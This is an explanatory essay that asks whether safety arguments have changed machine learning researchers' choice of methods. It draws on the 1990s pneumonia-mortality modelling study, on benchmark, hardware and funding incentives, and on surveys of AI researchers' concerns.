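# Have safety arguments ever changed which methods machine learning researchers chose to pursue?

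## What it means for an argument to change a method

In machine learning, programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers choose among many techniques, usually on the basis of accuracy, cost and convenience. A safety argument is a reason for or against a research choice based on harm the resulting system could do. The term covers ethical arguments about bias, privacy and misuse as well as arguments about physical injury. Researchers often make such arguments, but it is harder to establish whether the arguments have changed what anyone builds, and a much retold study of pneumonia patients from the 1990s shows why.

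### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. Many hospital patients would have recovered at home on antibiotics, more cheaply and in more comfort. The group tried to predict which patients were likely to die, using only information a doctor can get when a patient arrives, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight techniques on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The group built each model from 9,847 of the records and tested it on the other 4,352.

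One technique was a neural network, which passes a patient's measurements through layers of simple calculating units and adjusts the connections between them until the output fits the known results. The pneumonia network had about 600 adjustable numbers, and nobody could tell what they meant medically. Researchers call a system a black-box model when its calculations are too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Another technique produced a list of if-then rules. One rule classed patients as likely to survive if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a set level.

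The best-known part of the story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to the paper, the rule-based program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

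If the rules contained this error, the neural network almost certainly contained it too. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without any asthmatic patients. What worried them was the errors they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might have concluded that pregnancy was protective. So the team went forward with logistic regression, an older statistical technique that adds up weighted findings:

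log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of death, each x is a finding such as age or asthma, and each b is a weight that the program estimates from the data. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, as a negative weight, but a doctor can see that weight. If it were −0.5 (an invented figure), asthma would multiply a patient's odds of dying by about 0.6, and anyone who knew the pattern was misleading could set the weight to zero or make it positive.

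How much accuracy the team gave up depends on the data and the measure. Caruana and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who lived. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would score 0.5. On one data set, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the other, which held the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

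*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later reported figures for a separate group of 2,287 patients that match the larger gap. Those models predicted severe complications and certain emergencies in intensive care as well as death. The 1997 comparison by Cooper and colleagues had used yet another measure, the share of patients who died among those a model predicted would survive. On that measure, all eight models came within one percentage point of each other, and none differed reliably from logistic regression. The team estimated that detecting a difference between logistic regression and the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some comparisons. The usual summary, that the network was the most accurate model, is therefore much better supported for the small data set than for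 the large one.

### From problem to release

Once a machine learning researcher has a problem and some data, the next stage is to build a model that fits the data. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, place the choice between simple and black-box models at this stage. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the stage more formally as choosing a family of possible prediction rules and then having a program search it for the rule that best fits the examples. A wide family such as neural networks can capture complicated patterns but gives results that are hard to read, while a narrow one such as logistic regression gives readable results but may miss some of those patterns.

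Because a flexible model can memorise its training examples, researchers test it on data it has not seen. When many groups work on the same problem, they often score and rank their methods on a shared test called a benchmark. Researchers report the scores in a paper, and then they or their employer decide whether to publish, sell or use the program and the data.

A safety argument can bear on three separate decisions along this path:

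- **Topic choice** is the decision about which problem to work on.
- **Method choice** is the decision about which technique to use on it, such as a decision tree or a neural network.
- **Release choice** is the decision about what to publish or put into use, and for whom.

The pneumonia study is hard to classify as a case about method or about release. The safety argument concerned which model to use in a planned clinical trial with real patients, which was a choice of method for the trial. Fear of harm did not stop anyone from continuing to build neural networks, test them or write them up. Nobody has suggested that it gave the team its topic either, which came from a research programme on cheaper health care.

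### Four premises and four tests

To claim that a safety argument changed a method is to claim that it was a cause. The claim has four premises:

1. Somebody made the argument before the researchers chose.
2. The researchers knew the argument and accepted it.
3. Their choice then changed.
4. Without the argument, it would not have changed.

The fourth premise is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if nobody had made the argument. Nobody can observe this directly, and most disputes about influence end up being about it. Each of the four tests below checks for evidence we would expect to find if the premises were true.

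The *timing* test follows from the first and third premises. An argument that appeared after the researchers had switched methods cannot have caused the switch. This is the only test that can refute a claim outright.

*Stated reason* bears on the second premise. Researchers who accepted an argument may have said so in writing, and a note written at the time is better evidence than a later recollection. The absence of a written statement is weaker evidence against acceptance than it seems, because technical papers seldom explain why researchers dropped an option.

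*Cost accepted* is indirect evidence for the second and fourth premises together. Researchers who give up accuracy, money or speed are acting against the motives that normally explain their choices, so something else must have influenced them. An argument can also change a choice without requiring such a sacrifice, and in that case this test provides no evidence either way.

*Absence of a sufficient rival cause* bears directly on the fourth premise. If some other consideration would have produced the same choice by itself, the argument made no difference to the outcome, however sincerely people believed it. If the rival consideration favored the same choice but was not sufficient to produce it, the argument may still have made the difference.

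### The tests applied to the pneumonia case

If Caruana's account is right, the asthma rule came before the decision, as it must have if it influenced that decision. The papers from the period do not confirm this. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues called the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, because a doctor could not easily inspect a network or correct it with medical knowledge, but they reported neither the asthma rule nor a decision to keep the network away from patients. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already published the general worry in 1995, warning in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that their data covered only people in hospital. Any model built from such data assumes that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home, and the asthmatics are a clear counterexample.

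The team's stated reason for using logistic regression was safety. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the team acted in an effort to "do no harm", and Caruana (2017) gave the same reason in slides for a talk. But both accounts date from about twenty years later, and Caruana is the only one of the 2015 paper's six authors whose name is also on the 1997 paper.

Judging by the 2005 paper, which Caruana also co-wrote, the team had probably not turned against black-box models on principle. They chose a neural network as the best predictor, estimated that acting on its predictions in American emergency departments might save about $1.5 billion a year, and urged colleagues to seek the highest possible predictive performance. They called the estimate preliminary and wanted experiments before anyone relied on it, so they did not contradict the earlier caution. Yet 132 of the 394 test patients whom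 the network would have sent home had been in hospital, and the team assumed that these patients would have fared the same at home, which is the assumption the asthma rule had exposed.

The team's caution meant a modest loss of predictive performance, smaller than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 800 patients, and it dropped to 0.774 only with the full 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its variables. The readable rule-based model scored 0.851 on the same patients, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the larger data set, the loss was smaller still. Even a small loss mattered, because the same researchers valued each percentage-point reduction in admissions at $89 million a year. It is unclear which of these figures the team had when they made their decision.

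The main difficulty is ruling out other causes. Ambrosino and colleagues described the ideal model as one that used only a few findings and was simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. A network with 46 variables and 600 weights could not meet that description. Logistic regression was also the standard method in medical studies, and the team's medical collaborators had already developed the version used in the 1997 comparison. Meanwhile, *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presented a simple clinical rule, derived from 14,199 inpatients, that sorted people into five classes. As late as 2005, the team expected that hospitals' electronic records would not be able to supply the network's data for another 10 to 15 years.

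Someone who takes Caruana's side can fairly reply that a trial is a special setting, where researchers could have brought their own computer and typed in the data, and that the 2015 paper describes the network as a strong candidate for such a trial. This makes it plausible that the safety argument settled which model the team would try on patients. It gives much less support to the idea that hospitals would otherwise have used a neural network in the 1990s. Most likely, the argument was sincere and had some influence on a decision that practical considerations already favoured.

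Caruana later came to think that the hidden errors were real. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he wrote that the old network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk of death, which nobody noticed at the time. This is evidence of the argument's soundness but not of its influence, because researchers can ignore a sound argument or be persuaded by an unsound one.

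The same project contains a less famous but better documented change of method. Rule-learning programs are normally designed to make as few mistakes as possible, with all mistakes treated alike. The pneumonia team's clinicians considered it far worse to call a patient low-risk who then died than to admit someone unnecessarily. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore gave the dangerous mistake a larger penalty and raised it step by step. When both mistakes carried the same penalty, the program was right about 90% of the time, but it classed almost everyone as low-risk, and 422 of those patients had died. When the penalty for the dangerous mistake was 30 times as large, only 15 patients in the low-risk group had died. Overall accuracy fell to 45%, and the share of patients whom the model would send home fell from 99% to 35%.

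Here a single document from the time records both the reason and the change, and the team gave up some of the reduction in admissions that the project was meant to achieve. Doctors would have refused the first version because it endangered patients, so even if the team only wanted a model that doctors would use, that motive is hardly separate from safety.

### Relabelling, better performance and compliance

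Three other things can be mistaken for the influence of a safety argument. One is relabelling, where researchers continue their existing work but start describing it as safety. A hospital that has used logistic regression for decades and now advertises it as transparent and safe AI has changed only how it describes the method. The timing test usually catches this. A new label may still affect which topics researchers choose later, by attracting money and students, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

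Researchers may also adopt a safer method because it performs better. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each finding plus a few terms for pairs of findings. People can read and edit it much as they can a logistic regression. It scored an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular black-box technique that combines many decision trees. A researcher who picks the readable model for this task may care about patients or may only want the top score, and the choice looks the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce what people are predicted to prefer, raises this problem on a much larger scale, because it also had commercial value.

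Researchers may also change a method to comply with a rule. The 2015 paper includes a second study, on patients who return to hospital within 30 days, which the review board at Columbia University Medical Center approved. A researcher who changes a design to satisfy such a board, or a law, may not be persuaded by the reasons behind the rule. The safety argument may then have influenced the design indirectly, by persuading the people who wrote the rule. One way to distinguish compliance from persuasion is to look at what researchers do where the rule doesn't apply, or what they did before it took effect.

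A safety argument concerns the finished system, so some ethical limits on research are not safety arguments. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues explained that the ideal data would come from sending patients home or to hospital at random, and that such an experiment would be unethical. The harm would come from the study itself and fall on its subjects. The force of a safety argument can also depend on how the system is used. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called a model that links asthma to lower risk a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the care patients actually get. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

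### What one case can show about a field

One well-documented case is enough to show that safety arguments sometimes matter, and it can also show how. In Pittsburgh, for example, a readable model happened to run alongside an unreadable one, and an error in the first raised suspicion about the second.

The pneumonia study cannot show how often safety arguments change methods. People retell it because it is striking, while teams that heard a similar warning and used the network anyway have left no comparable anecdote. Retellings also exaggerate the outcome. Liang writes that the researchers chose to "deploy" logistic regression, but the 2015 account describes preparations for a clinical trial. Medicine is also an unusual setting. Doctors sat on the project team, had a professional duty to the patients, and could recognise a false statement about asthma on sight. Someone who trains a program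 to label photographs or complete sentences may have no such colleague.

A claim about machine learning as a whole therefore needs different evidence. It needs reports from many researchers about their own decisions, and data on how the mix of topics and techniques in published papers has changed, including whether the change began before or after the arguments appeared.

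## Benchmarks, funding and publication as rival causes

Researchers may change methods for reasons other than safety arguments. They need results that reviewers will accept, tools that work and funding for both. Whether these needs are enough to explain a change of method without safety arguments depends on how strong they are and which methods they favour.

### Benchmark rankings

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, about the changes of method they had lived through. They spoke to each for about an hour between November 2022 and May 2023, and checked the recollections against citations and wording in the field's papers. The sample leaned towards North America and towards people who had stayed in the field and succeeded.

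Senior interviewees remembered a small community funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which did not ask for specific results. Researchers showed each other demonstrations and were impressed when a machine did something no machine had done before. In the 1990s, programs that learned statistical patterns from text began to replace programs built from hand-written rules. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, came out in 1993 and gave researchers a common test, and they started competing for higher scores. One interviewee traced the change in funding to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted measurements every year.

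Interviewees disagreed about whether this was good for the field. Some regretted that ideas lost their funding if they did not score well immediately, as happened to neural networks until about 2011. Others said that benchmarks had freed the field from techniques that people admired for their elegance but that performed badly. Both groups described a field in which methods survive by scoring well. A property that the score does not measure, such as whether a doctor can understand the model, does not improve a method's ranking.

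The interviewees also described a cycle that begins with an influential paper. Researchers apply the new method to one task after another until the easy gains run out. They then turn to the method's flaws, and work on interpretability, bias and efficiency becomes more prominent. This is a rival explanation for some of the growth in safety-related topics. Researchers may study a method's faults because further improvements have become hard to publish, rather than because someone has convinced them that the faults are dangerous. Arguments about harm could still influence which faults they study.

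### What reviewers reward

Benchmark scores affect careers mainly through peer review. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that a better score is the only kind of result that researchers don't have to justify further to reviewers. One said that anyone who breaks with the current approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Interviewees complained much more often about the growth of the field. A senior researcher in industry said that most reviewers are now junior people who have not seen the effort behind earlier papers.

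Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what authors offer these reviewers. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They defined a value as any property that authors treated as desirable in research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and worked through ten papers together until everyone agreed. They added new values as they found them, which brought the final list to 59.

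| What the paper appeals to or mentions | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| A need in society | 32% |
| Possible harm | 2% |

Only one of the two papers that mentioned possible harm went on to discuss it. Papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in pictures did not mention possible harm. Efficiency usually meant being able to build something larger, and only 15% of the papers that promoted efficiency also promoted needing few resources.

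The finding about harm is also one of the more reliable ones. Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers, and Birhane and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for the discussion of harm but 0.45 for which values a paper contained. The exact percentages for individual values are therefore less certain, although the gap between 96% and 2% is far too wide for labelling errors to explain.

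Authors may have had concerns that they left out of their papers, so the study can't show what they privately thought. It is better evidence about the incentive, since the papers reflect what successful authors expected their reviewers to care about. The study also ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began to ask authors about the wider effects of their work.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this kind of reading in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values and built word lists to detect each value. On test sentences, the detectors had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses sentences or flags the wrong ones. They then ran the detectors on 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and journals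 across 32 subfields.

AI subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. This agrees with the hand-labelled study and comes from a far larger sample. Seven of the ten values also became more common across the AI subfields over the decade. Jiang and colleagues think AI researchers have become more explicit about their values in general. The increase does not show growing concern about harm, because only two of the ten values concern ethics or society, and they do not say which seven increased or give a percentage for any of them.

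### Hardware and software

A method also needs a machine that can run it quickly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a name for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were badly suited to the huge number of simple multiplications a large network needs. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. Neural networks became practical when researchers began running them on GPUs, after much of the field had given up on the method.

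Programming languages had a similar effect. For decades AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which are good for manipulating logical statements but awkward for neural networks. A more recent example in the essay is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that runs poorly on chips built for mainstream networks.

Hooker's claim also depends on a counterfactual, which is how well a losing idea would have done with the right hardware. Neural networks are a persuasive example because they succeeded once they eventually had suitable chips. Capsule networks may have failed because they lacked suitable hardware, or they may just be a worse method.

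Researchers also have some influence over chip makers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing software for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. But most of the pressure still favours the dominant method. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text that lacks efficient hardware.

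Gururaja and colleagues found what they call a software lottery in language research. Their interviewees used to write programs from scratch, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Now most use the same few free libraries and often the same ready-trained models. One said, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited the paper that introduced BERT, a language model that anyone could download and adapt. Not all of them used the model, but only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% in a single year.

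The shared software has made it easier to start doing research. Interviewees said that new students need a few weeks to get started instead of six months. It has also made work that the libraries do not support harder by comparison. A safety technique that is an option in a popular library may take an afternoon to try, while one that requires its own software may take most of a year and leave the researcher with a lower score.

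### Did deep learning win on merit?

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is the largest recent change of method in the field. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that its rise embodied social and political values. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Researchers commit themselves to a type of model, and this commitment shapes which problems they work on and which resources they try to obtain.
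2. Different types do well under different conditions, and their supporters disagree about which conditions matter, so no neutral test can show which type is best.
3. When one type becomes dominant, the conditions that suit it become the normal conditions for judging every type.
4. Those conditions have social and political consequences, so preferring them puts some values ahead of others.
5. The rise of deep learning therefore promoted certain values, whether or not anyone intended it.

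Their main evidence is ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2010 and 2011 nobody entered a deep learning model, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

Dotan and Milli point out that deep learning was winning contests before its ImageNet victory. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four in computer vision between May 2011 and September 2012, but these had much less effect on the field. They think ImageNet mattered more partly because of its size. It had about 1.46 million images in 2010, while the older and better established PASCAL contest had 19,737. Winning on such a large dataset persuaded people that progress would come from more data and more computing power, the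 conditions in which deep learning does best. Before 2012 the computing power used for leading results doubled about every two years, and afterwards it doubled every three to four months.

For the fourth step, they argue that expensive computing concentrates power in rich companies and uses a lot of energy, and that collecting huge data sets threatens privacy. Judging models mainly by accuracy also gives less weight to whether people can understand them.

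Many researchers would answer that deep learning simply worked better. AlexNet cut the best earlier error rate by more than a third, on a test that supporters of other methods had entered voluntarily and been winning. Neural networks also spread through speech and language research, which justified the hope that they would do well elsewhere. On this view, neural networks' earlier wins were preliminary evidence, and researchers sensibly waited for a large and difficult test before abandoning methods they knew.

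This reply is strong against the suggestion that the contest was biased towards deep learning in 2012, because the field had not yet reorganised itself around large data sets. It is weaker against the second step, because "better" here means more accurate when data and computing are plentiful. Someone who cared most about privacy or energy could accept all the ImageNet results and still prefer another method.

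Both explanations leave little role for safety arguments. If deep learning won on accuracy, concern about harm was not needed to explain the change. If values influenced how methods were compared, they did so through the choice of test, not because researchers weighed privacy against accuracy. Dotan and Milli suggest, however, that growing interest in fairness and interpretability might lead researchers to favour other types of model, which can be checked against the history of those two subjects.

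### Employers and funders

Companies have become much more prominent in machine learning research. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with an author from one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%. Of the 2018 and 2019 papers, 79% had a corporate tie through authorship or funding.

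Highly cited papers overstate the share for the field as a whole. Birhane and colleagues also report Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed's broader count of papers at 57 computer science conferences. About 10% of papers at ICML and NeurIPS had a company author in 2005, and by 2019 the share was 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS. All these figures predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show the direction of the trend but not its current level.

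A corporate author on a paper does not prove that the company chose the method, since companies may hire people who were already doing the work they want. Companies' influence is easier to see in what researchers can afford. Some of the people who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues worried about an "upper class of AI" whose large models everyone else must build on but cannot reproduce. A university group that objects to such a model on safety grounds can decline to use it but cannot train a safer one of the same size.

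Public funders have similar power, as Tether's demand for yearly measurements suggests, and they can also use it to promote safety. DARPA later paid for a programme on explainable AI, and other funders have set money aside for safety research.

### The cost of leaving a speciality

A researcher convinced by a safety argument may still find it expensive to act on. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, using data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research and sometimes invites proposals on particular topics. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, the data covered 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the wording of their earlier abstracts with that of the invitation.

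Myers estimated in a 2018 working paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018) that it took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference". The published version's abstract mentions only a substantial amount of funding, so the $1 million figure is best treated as rough. Myers also found that scientists who pursue these targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

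In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers across science move away from their earlier work. The data covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). The further researchers moved, the harder it was to publish the new paper, the fewer citations it received and the less likely it was to be among the most cited 5%. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields, career stages and levels of funding.

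The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an urgent reason to change subject. Papers about the disease generally had more impact than other papers because so many people wanted the information, but researchers who had come from distant subjects still did markedly worse. A warning about AI would presumably work similarly, and might make a new topic more rewarding for everyone while still leaving the specialists who move furthest at a disadvantage.

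Moving may cause only part of the penalty. An anonymous reviewer suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could explain some of it. People who move may also differ from those who stay, for instance because their earlier work was going badly.

Machine learning seems to change direction more easily than these studies suggest. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, taking the share of all papers from under 4% to about 19% in three years. Papers on diffusion models, best known for generating images,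 went from about 128 to 2,101 over the same period.

Keywords make the change look more sudden than it was, because authors do not always list a tool they take for granted. In 2021, nearly half of the language papers in the main archive already cited BERT, which is itself a language model. Khanbayov and Kurban also make no claim about causes. Still, the timing fits a response to a spectacular new product much better than a response to an argument.

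Two things may explain why a field can change methods so fast when changing direction is so hard for individuals. First, many authors are new and have no speciality to leave. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Second, Myers and Hill et al. measured changes of subject, while someone who works on translation can adopt a new kind of model and keep working on translation. Shared software makes the majority's methods easy to adopt, and the main difficulty falls on researchers who want to pursue different ones.

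### What the rival causes predict

If benchmarks, funding and publication influence researchers as strongly as they seem to, safety arguments would succeed mainly where acting on them takes little effort or benefits researchers in other ways. Researchers would be more willing to add something to a neural network, such as a filter or a way of explaining its output, than to replace it with a different kind of model. They would be more likely to take up a safety problem once it had a benchmark, because they could then publish better scores. They would also adopt a safer technique quickly if it made a product more useful.

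In all these cases, the rewards might have been enough without the safety argument. If benchmarks, funding and publication mostly determine which methods researchers choose, researchers should rarely accept a lower score, give up a publication or refuse a technique their competitors use. Many examples of such choices would count against that explanation.

An argument can have a large effect even if most researchers ignore it, as long as it persuades the people who set their incentives. Tether did not have to convince language researchers that measurement was a good idea, because DARPA was paying for their work. A funder, employer or conference that took a safety argument seriously could redirect many researchers in the same way. The researchers' papers would then look like an ordinary response to money or rules, and evidence of the argument's influence would be found in the organization's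 own records of why it acted.

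## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers who accept a safety argument may only agree that the risk is real. They may also want other people to work on it, or they may change their own research. Most surveys cover researchers' beliefs about the risk and their views on what others should do. There is much less evidence on whether researchers change their own work, where benchmarks, funding and publication would hold them back.

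### Belief that the risks are real

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results for 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely different outcomes would be. In 2023, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. More respondents worried about harms closer to the present, with 86% saying that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern.

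In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing some in up to three.

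| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Black-box models | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate. The figure is low partly because "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, is counted separately. Together the two categories come to at most 7.4%. The result is also compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

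Most of the worries in the table could support a safety argument, but nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that such answers treat the technology as neutral and its users as the problem. Researchers who see the danger this way have reason to support laws against misuse, but little reason to build a different kind of model. Worries about the models themselves, such as bias or unreadable calculations, were less common. Still, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, so most were not only blaming users.

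### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise safety research compared with the current level. It defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making AI more capable. The share of respondents who wanted safety research prioritised more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be sampling error, even though only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The two-point increase in 2023 could easily be sampling error. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. Respondents' support for safety research barely changed over that period, although the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

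In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported the same 68% among 524 researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2019. They had changed the definition, so this doesn't establish that the whole increase came before 2020. Their definition covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what the operator intends, which many researchers already work on and might like to see funded. AI Impacts got 68% with its own definition three years later, so the growth since 2016 is probably real, but its timing is less clear.

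Respondents to each survey also compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done at the time. If the amount of safety research grew between surveys, a steady 70% means people wanted more of it in 2023 than they did in 2022. The answers do not show how much more they wanted, or what they would give up to get it.

Respondents can say that society should do more without changing what they work on themselves. Grace and colleagues asked a question closer to respondents' own choices. They summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced system would carry out people's requests to the letter, even where the result is not what they wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI,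 perhaps partly because many thought it was harder. They rated the problem as more important and more urgent than respondents had in 2016. Many researchers now seem to accept Russell's argument without concluding that they should work on the problem.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a more recent survey in which 77% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all tasks). This is again a statement of priorities, and a researcher could agree with it without changing any current project.

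### Disputes over wording and response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain those researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" because they did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know what the researchers believe.

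Wording affects the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do all human tasks, the forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about all human jobs instead, that date moved to 2116. Answers varied less across three different questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with between 41% and 51% of respondents putting the chance at 10% or more. Answers to the question about safety research were also fairly stable. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI, and it made no difference to their answers.

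The UCL question has a different limitation because it asks for only one worry. The answers show which worry comes to mind first, but not how seriously respondents take others. A researcher who named job losses may also support much more work on alignment.

All of these surveys had low response rates. AI Impacts reported 15% in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues reported 17%. The UCL team reported 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, but it analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4% of the 99,516 people it emailed. AI Impacts paid participants and gave few hints about the subject beforehand, while the UCL team offered no payment.

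Low response rates bias a survey most when people with strong views are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This is evidence that committed campaigners did not dominate the sample, though such checks cannot show what non-respondents believed. The two funders of the AI Impacts survey, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. That is a reason to examine the survey's questions closely, but it is not evidence that the answers are wrong.

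Settling these disputes would give a better estimate of how many researchers are worried, but it would not show whether worried researchers work differently.

### Work that researchers say they would refuse

Zhang and colleagues asked about respondents' own conduct in one area, work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Of all respondents, 58% strongly opposed researchers doing such work. Among everyone who opposed it, strongly or not, 75% said they would avoid it if their own organisation took it up, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to. Only 20% of respondents strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

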